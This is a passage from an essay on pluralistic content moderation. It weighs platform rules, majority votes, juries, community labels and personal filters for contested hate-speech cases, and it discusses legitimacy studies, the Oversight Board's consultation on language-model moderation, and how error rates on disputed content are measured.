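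| A classifier trained on human disagreement | 0.73 |

The combined signal is useful but far from reliable, and simply counting the five decisions gives about half of its advantage over stated confidence. The signal also predicts disagreement of any kind, including disagreement caused by careless rating, and Wawer and Chudziak acknowledge that they cannot identify the cause. Their tests measured how well the system found divisive items, not whether people then made better decisions about them.

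Full panels would be too expensive even if they judged only contested tweets. The plan to prevent 80% of exposure to hate on Twitter involves reviewing about 5.8 million tweets a day. If one in seven were contested and each of those went to 96 members of a single group, the panels alone would need about 99,000 moderators, more than four times the plan's entire staff.

Checking the model takes far fewer human ratings than judging every comment, and Amin and colleagues recommend regular audits by people. Suppose five members of a group rate each of 1,000 randomly chosen comments. If the model's errors vary by about 20 points from comment to comment, these 5,000 ratings would measure its average bias for that group to within about two points. At six cents a rating, they would cost about $300. The sample has to include comments that the software did not send to people, or the audit will miss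 contested comments that the software failed to recognise. The audit should also report results by topic, since a model that overestimates a group's objections to one kind of joke and underestimates them for another can have an average bias of zero.

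## Who decides which judgement counts?

Even if a website knew what every user thought of a comment, it would still have to decide what to do when they disagreed. In the invented example, 20% of group A and 70% of group B call the satirical remark about a religious teaching toxic. Suppose the website has 100 users from each group, most of group B follow the religion, and everyone who calls the remark toxic wants it removed, while everyone else wants it kept. The website would overrule 90 users by leaving the remark up and 110 by taking it down.

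### Six ways to settle a disagreement

| Who decides | What happens to the remark | Users overruled |
|---|---|---|
| The platform, with one written rule for everyone | Stays up if the rule permits mockery of religious teachings, comes down if it doesn't | 90 or 110 |
| The majority of users | Stays up | 90 |
| The targeted group | Comes down | 110 |
| A jury that the operator chooses | More likely to stay up with six seats for each group, more likely to come down with eight for group B | 90 or 110 |
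| Each community, on its own pages | Stays up in A's community, comes down in B's | 50 |
| Each user, in their own feed | Disappears only for those who object | None, as far as their own feed is concerned |

Platforms usually apply one written rule to everyone. The South African public-interest law organisation LRC (2023) found that the major platforms' hate speech policies apply as written in every country. This favours people who share the rule-writer's norms and disadvantages groups with different norms wherever the platforms operate.

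Majority rule favours the larger group, and the answer changes with the membership. A small group that disagrees with everyone else loses every time.

Giving priority to the targeted group helps the people who are insulted, but it overrules 80 members of group A and the 30 members of group B who don't mind the remark, one of whom may have written it. The target can also be hard to identify. If the teaching condemns gay people, a joke mocking it concerns them as well as the believers.

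A jury gives the operator the most control. Gordon and colleagues suggest giving jury seats to members of religious groups when a comment is about religion. For the satirical remark, the operator would have to choose among followers of that religion, followers of rival religions and people with no religion, and that choice could decide the verdict in advance.

Setting separate rules for each community overrules far fewer people, provided that users join communities that suit them. The people still overruled are dissenters within each community, such as a doubter in group B who has nowhere else to talk to fellow believers.

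Personal filters go furthest in letting each user's judgement count. *What If Moderation Didn't Mean Suppression?* (2025) objects that central moderation assumes one boundary of harm for everybody, and *Who Decides What Is Harmful?* (2026) proposes inferring a "sensitivity profile" for each user and filtering by it, on top of a platform's basic safety rules. Personal filtering suits content that harms people mainly when they read it, but it does little about incitement. If believers filter out a call to attack their temple, the people who might act on it may still see it.

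Platforms can combine these arrangements. *Understanding Community-Level Blocklists in Decentralized Social Media* (2025) distinguishes moderation by platforms, communities and individuals. Reddit users encounter all three.

### The case for one standard

People can read a written rule before they post, whereas under majority rule the decision on the satirical remark would depend on how many members of each group had joined the site that month. A single rule can also treat jokes about small and large religions alike, while a vote would probably protect the large religions better. And outsiders can hold a company to its rule by pointing to decisions that don't fit it. ECNL (2025), a European civil-society organisation, wants international human rights to be the common baseline when companies moderate with language models, partly because developers, regulators and campaigners can all work from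 it.

A vote is most likely to override the judgements of small groups. In *Whose Judgments Count?*, Chen and Lee (2026) studied this using ratings that Kumar and colleagues had collected from Americans, who were also asked whether each comment should stay up. In each simulated run, they drew a team of 20 raters and let one randomly chosen member's recorded answer decide each comment. They then calculated how much of the toxicity perceived by each group had been removed.

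As the share of men on the team rose from 10% to 90%, the reduction for women fell from 22.5% to 12%. Lesbian, gay and bisexual users did worse than other users until they made up about 40% of the team, far more than their share of the population. Black users had the smallest reduction of any racial group, between 10.6% and 13.5%, on all four realistic teams that Chen and Lee tried, including one that matched the US population. When panels of five voted, Black users needed about 60% of the seats to do as well as white users.

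The main simulation may exaggerate how far teams protect their own groups. Each comment had only about five ratings, so the person who decided on a comment may also have supplied much of the evidence about how toxic their group found it. The pattern did persist with larger panels, which relied mostly on predicted decisions and so were less affected by this overlap. Chen and Lee also measured only the toxicity that removals eliminated, not any harm to the people whose comments were removed.

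A rule against slurs protects gay users however few there are. Chen and Lee prefer jury learning, which can give a small group more seats than its proportional share. Both remedies take the decision away from the majority.

### Whose values does the standard contain?

A written rule protects a minority only if whoever writes it recognises the harm. In *Building a Culture of (Digital) Safety* (2026), Lauwerends complains that no mainstream platform has adopted language that specifically protects Black users from anti-Black harassment or misogynoir (contempt for Black women). Lauwerends writes for Blacksky, an online community built by and for Black users. A standard that applies equally to everyone can still silence some people more than others. The article cites a 2024 study by Lee and colleagues, in which both automated systems and human users disproportionately flagged people's accounts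 of racial discrimination as toxic.

Platforms also disagree about what the single standard should be. Karg's *Would it stay up?* compares the hate speech rules of nine platforms, using texts from the Platform Governance Archive at the University of Bremen. Between 2022 and 2026, the nine platforms changed what they prohibit or allow 20 times, not counting rewording. Truth Social has no hate speech rule. X, TikTok, LinkedIn and Truth Social name milder outcomes than removal, such as a label or reduced reach.

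Karg uses CoPE, the policy-conditioned classifier, to judge a set of test statements under each version. One statement criticises a religion's teaching, much as the satirical remark does. CoPE marked it for removal under Snapchat's 2022 rule. Karg counts this as a mistake, because the statement attacks an idea and not people. But the rule banned content that "demeans, defames, or promotes discrimination" on the basis of religion, and groups A and B could reasonably disagree about whether mocking a teaching demeans the people who believe it. CoPE also classified criticism of immigration policy as banned under three versions of Snapchat's rule. These results come from one model, and a platform's moderators may apply the rules differently.

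Earlier changes mostly made the rules broader. The Future of Free Speech's *Scope Creep* (2023) examined eight platforms and found that they had moved from banning the promotion of hatred or racist speech to banning a long list of content, including harmful stereotypes, conspiracy theories and curses aimed at protected groups. Meta then narrowed its rules in January 2025. Its Oversight Board, which reviews the company's moderation decisions, said that Meta had announced those changes "hastily" and given no sign that it had considered their effect on human rights, according to The Guardian's *Meta 'hastily' changed moderation policy with little regard to impact* (2025).

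Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Meta's lax community standards have led to increased harassment* that the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, counted four times as many hateful comments on Facebook after the change. The count depends on what the group considers hateful, and the timing of the rise does not prove that the new rule caused it. Still, the episode weakens the argument from predictability, because users can rely on a single standard only until the company changes it, and they have no vote in that decision.

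### Do people accept decisions more readily when their group had a say?

Supporters of pluralism often argue that people will tolerate a decision they dislike if people like them helped make it. The evidence for this is mixed, and nearly all of it comes from the United States.

Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes*, showed about 100 Facebook users a series of posts, each with a randomly chosen decision attributed to a paid contractor, an algorithm, a panel of experts or a jury of Facebook users. They then measured how legitimate the process seemed to the users. Expert panels scored 1.7 points out of 20 higher than juries, which the researchers had expected to do best, and 1.8 points higher than algorithms. Juries did no better than algorithms. In their comments, 30% of participants worried that jurors would impose their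 own views.

Whether a participant agreed with the decision mattered much more, shifting the score by up to 7.4 points and explaining 27% of the variation. No process noticeably reduced the effect of disagreement, although a study of this size could have missed a modest difference. For the satirical remark, this suggests that most of the 90 or 110 overruled users will think less of the process whichever one the website chooses.

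A larger study is more favourable to juries. Martel, Berinsky and colleagues (2025), in *Perceived legitimacy of layperson and expert content moderators*, asked 3,000 Americans to imagine disagreeing with a moderation decision and to rate the legitimacy of the body that made it on a seven-point scale. This is the right test, because people seldom question the legitimacy of a decision they like. Experts in the subject averaged 4.2. An algorithm scored 1.2 points lower than the experts and only 0.2 points higher than a coin flip.

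Juries of three ordinary people were seen as less legitimate than the experts but more legitimate than the algorithm. Their perceived legitimacy rose when they were larger, nationally representative or politically balanced, or when jurors had passed a knowledge test or discussed the content with each other. A lay jury with the best combination of these features was seen as about as legitimate as a panel of experts. Republicans trusted experts less than Democrats did, but still more than they trusted the basic juries.

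This supports the idea that representation helps, but competence and discussion helped too. The study covered misleading content, and people might answer differently about hate speech, where experts have less claim to know the answer. Neither study told participants whether the jury included members of their own group, and neither tested simulated jurors. A jury-learning system is composed like a jury, but it is an algorithm whose jurors never deliberate, so users might see it as either a jury or an algorithm.

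Reddit communities write their own rules, and *Reddit Rules and Rulers* (2025) found that opinions of a community's governance improved immediately after it added a rule. The finding covers rules of any type and doesn't show that members had a say in them.

Moderation professionals interviewed for *Content Moderation Futures* (2025) agreed that fully accurate moderation is impossible at scale, and wanted appeals and other forms of accountability to deal with the mistakes. One said that within a certain "window of legitimacy" a decision does not have to be popular, as long as people respect how the platform reached it.

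### Does counting every view give prejudice a vote?

Some people object to a comment because it degrades others, and some accept it because they share the contempt it expresses. One comment in D3CODE congratulates Uganda on its fight against homosexuality. A system that simply averages raters' answers about this comment treats indifference to persecution as one more cultural perspective.

People can also vote for removal out of prejudice, as when users flagged accounts of discrimination in the study by Lee and colleagues. A list of forbidden content doesn't protect against such votes, so a second list is needed, of speech that no vote can remove.

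A lenient rating does not show that the rater is prejudiced, although people sometimes use appeals to free speech as a cover for prejudice. In *Illusory interparty disagreement*, Solomon, Hall and colleagues (2024) found that American Democrats and Republicans almost entirely agreed about which kinds of hate speech most deserved censorship, and differed mainly over how much to censor. They also cite evidence that people with more racial prejudice are more likely to invoke free speech when the issue involves race, but not otherwise.

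One reply to the objection is to set a floor, a minimum list of prohibited harms that no group can vote away. Such a list could build on some existing public agreement. For *Citizen preferences for online hate speech regulation*, Munzert, Traunmüller and colleagues (2025) showed invented social media posts to 2,622 Germans and Americans, and found that the type and severity of the message shaped people's judgements more than its context did. Many supported deleting hateful posts, but few wanted the people who wrote them to lose their jobs. Other research, summarised in *Ideology and free speech values predict content moderation preferences*, has found mixed evidence on whether the target's identity matters. In one study people supported regulating extreme or threatening speech whoever its target was, but in another they were more willing to act on threats against LGBTQ people than on similar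 threats against other groups.

International law offers one possible floor. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (ICCPR) requires states to prohibit advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred that amounts to incitement to discrimination, hostility or violence. This would rule out a call to attack believers but not a joke about their teaching. The floor is low, since even Facebook's first hate speech rule, which covered "singling out" people for their identity, prohibited much more, as The Future of Free Speech points out. The covenant's wording also leaves out hatred based on sex or sexual orientation, so it would not clearly cover the comment about Uganda. A platform that wants to protect gay users has to raise the floor itself and defend its choice.

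A second reply is to give more weight to the people whom the content affects. If each member of group B counts *w* times as much as a member of group A, the remark comes down when

$$\frac{0.20 + 0.70\,w}{1 + w} > 0.5, \qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad w > 1.5.$$

The result depends on a number that somebody has to choose. Extra weight also does not distinguish an injury from an intolerant reaction. People upset by the sight of a gay couple could truthfully say that a wedding photograph affects them deeply.

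The remaining proposal is to count different views only where the disagreement is reasonable. The disagreement over the satirical remark seems reasonable, since one side cares about the freedom to criticise ideas and the other about respect for what people hold sacred, and a person can hold either view while accepting the other side as equals. Approval of persecution does not qualify, however many people share it. One version of Overton pluralism accepts a view because a large part of the population holds it, and the weakness of any such test is that it would accept approval of persecution if enough people shared it.

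### Who draws the last line?

If users vote on which views are reasonable, prejudiced users get to vote again. If a company decides alone, it brings back the single standard. National law has democratic authority in some countries, but in others blasphemy is a crime, so following the law could mean removing the remark that the line was meant to leave open. Human rights experts have a text to interpret, but they still have to decide what counts as "hostility".

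No procedure avoids this problem, because even a vote needs prior rules about who votes and on what. Every pluralist system therefore needs a single standard, though it can be much smaller than a full hate speech policy. The arguments for predictability and protecting minorities are strongest at this level, where the harm is grave. They are weaker for a joke about doctrine, where a wrong decision does less harm and communities or filters can accommodate both sides.

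Whoever draws the line can at least publish it before judging particular cases, explain which views it excludes, and let someone outside the company hear appeals. If the company draws the line privately, in the labels it collects or the prompt it writes, the people excluded have no published rule to challenge.

### Speaking for a group

Blacksky members vote on new moderation labels through a tool called the People's Assembly, then work with the site's safety team. Blacksky recently added a label for digital blackface, which includes non-Black people posing as Black online or using images of Black people to express their own emotions. Other labels cover digital misogynoir and anti-Black harassment.

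A label suits this kind of disagreement well. Many people would see nothing wrong with posting a reaction clip of a Black celebrity, and a worldwide ban would be hard to defend to them. With a label, a community that shares the concept can act on it without imposing it on everyone. Blacksky also comes close to meeting Hartmann and colleagues' call for affected communities to help define toxicity. But people whose posts receive the label may have had no vote if they aren't members. Lauwerends gives no figures on how many members vote, how often they are divided or how often the labels are wrong, so we can't yet compare Blacksky's results with those of a conventional platform.

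A community vote is also a majority vote. Chance and colleagues found little agreement about reclaimed slurs among people who shared the targeted identity. Only 21 of the 54 people who signed up for their study finished the task, which shows how selective participation can be. The people who speak for a group are rarely a random sample of it, and a member overruled by the majority may find it harder to complain about fellow members than about a distant company. The Global Network Initiative, an alliance of technology companies, campaigners and academics, argues that community moderation has to account for differences in power within communities, and that platforms remain responsible when their tools shape how communities operate.

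Members of a group can contribute knowledge without claiming to represent everyone in it. CyberWell (2026), a non-profit organisation that works against online antisemitism, describes an AI-generated video of Hitler dancing outside Auschwitz, captioned with a minus sign, "6 million" and a juice-box emoji. "Juice" sounds like "Jews", so the caption celebrates the Holocaust. A moderator who misses the code needs only an explanation, not a poll of Jewish users, because few people who understood the caption would defend it. Representation matters more when the group itself disagrees about a post.

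### The Oversight Board's consultation

CyberWell described the video in a submission to the Oversight Board, which opened a consultation on language models in content moderation on October 1, 2026. Meta had announced in March that it would use more advanced AI to moderate. In *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, who chair the Board, wrote that Meta says its models will work in 98% of the languages people speak online. They welcomed the prospect of fewer wrongful removals and better explanations for users. They also warned that AI still struggles with sarcasm, humour and coded language, and urged Meta to publish test results for different cultures and conflict zones.

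In *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026), the Oversight Board asks how language models compare with older classifiers and human reviewers, when a system should pass a case to a person, how to handle languages with little training data, how appeals should work, and how to test and audit the systems. The Board plans to write guidance for the whole industry, drawing partly on early, confidential access to Meta's new system. That access should make the guidance better informed, but outsiders will be unable to check some of the evidence.

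The Board does not directly ask whose judgement an audit should treat as correct when informed people disagree. It starts from human rights, so its approach is a single standard that allows for context. A respondent could still raise the issue under testing and auditing, and it affects every other question on the Board's list. Nobody can show that a model outperforms human reviewers on the satirical remark until somebody decides what the right answer is.

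### What is an error rate on contested content?

The EU's Digital Services Act already requires companies to publish such comparisons. Under Article 15, all but the smallest platforms must report at least once a year on their automated moderation, including indicators of its accuracy and possible rate of error. The largest platforms must break the accuracy figures down by official EU language. The law ties these figures to the company's purpose in using the system, so in practice a company can measure errors against its own rules, as its own reviewers interpret them.

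The same decisions can produce different error rates depending on whose judgement counts as correct. Suppose a classifier makes 1,000 decisions. On 900 clear cases it is wrong 2% of the time, which makes 18 errors. The other 100 comments resemble the satirical remark, and the classifier leaves them all up. If the platform's rule permits mockery of religious teachings, those 100 decisions are correct and the error rate is 1.8%. If the majority view in group B is the standard, all 100 are wrong and the rate is 11.8%. Comparing each decision with the opinion of one randomly chosen user gives an average error rate of 6.3%.

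Disagreement can be just as large when everyone applies the same rule. The Appeals Centre Europe, a Dublin body certified under the Act to settle disputes between users and platforms, checks decisions against the platforms' own policies. Glismann (2026) reports in *Plattformen schludern bei Hassrede und Accountsperren* that the centre examined the content in almost 3,000 cases and disagreed with the platform in 59% of them. In these cases, it thought platforms should have removed 70% of the posts that had been reported as hate speech but left up. It also thought 52% of the removals, across all kinds of content, were wrong.

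These percentages cover only decisions that people appealed because they already thought them wrong, so they are not error rates for moderation as a whole. They also don't separate careless moderation from cases where the two sides read a vague rule differently. Platforms must consider the Centre's decisions but need not follow them. Of the more than 1,000 hate speech cases that civil-society groups had brought and the Centre had decided, it knew of only a handful in which the platform complied.

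An error rate would be more informative if companies also reported who supplied the correct answers and how often those people disagreed. They would rarely disagree about clear cases, and the error rate there would mean roughly what readers expect. They would often disagree about comments like the satirical remark, and for these a company could also report the share of each affected group that would have decided differently. That share measures how many people the platform overruled, and it can be high even when the classifier has followed the rule perfectly.
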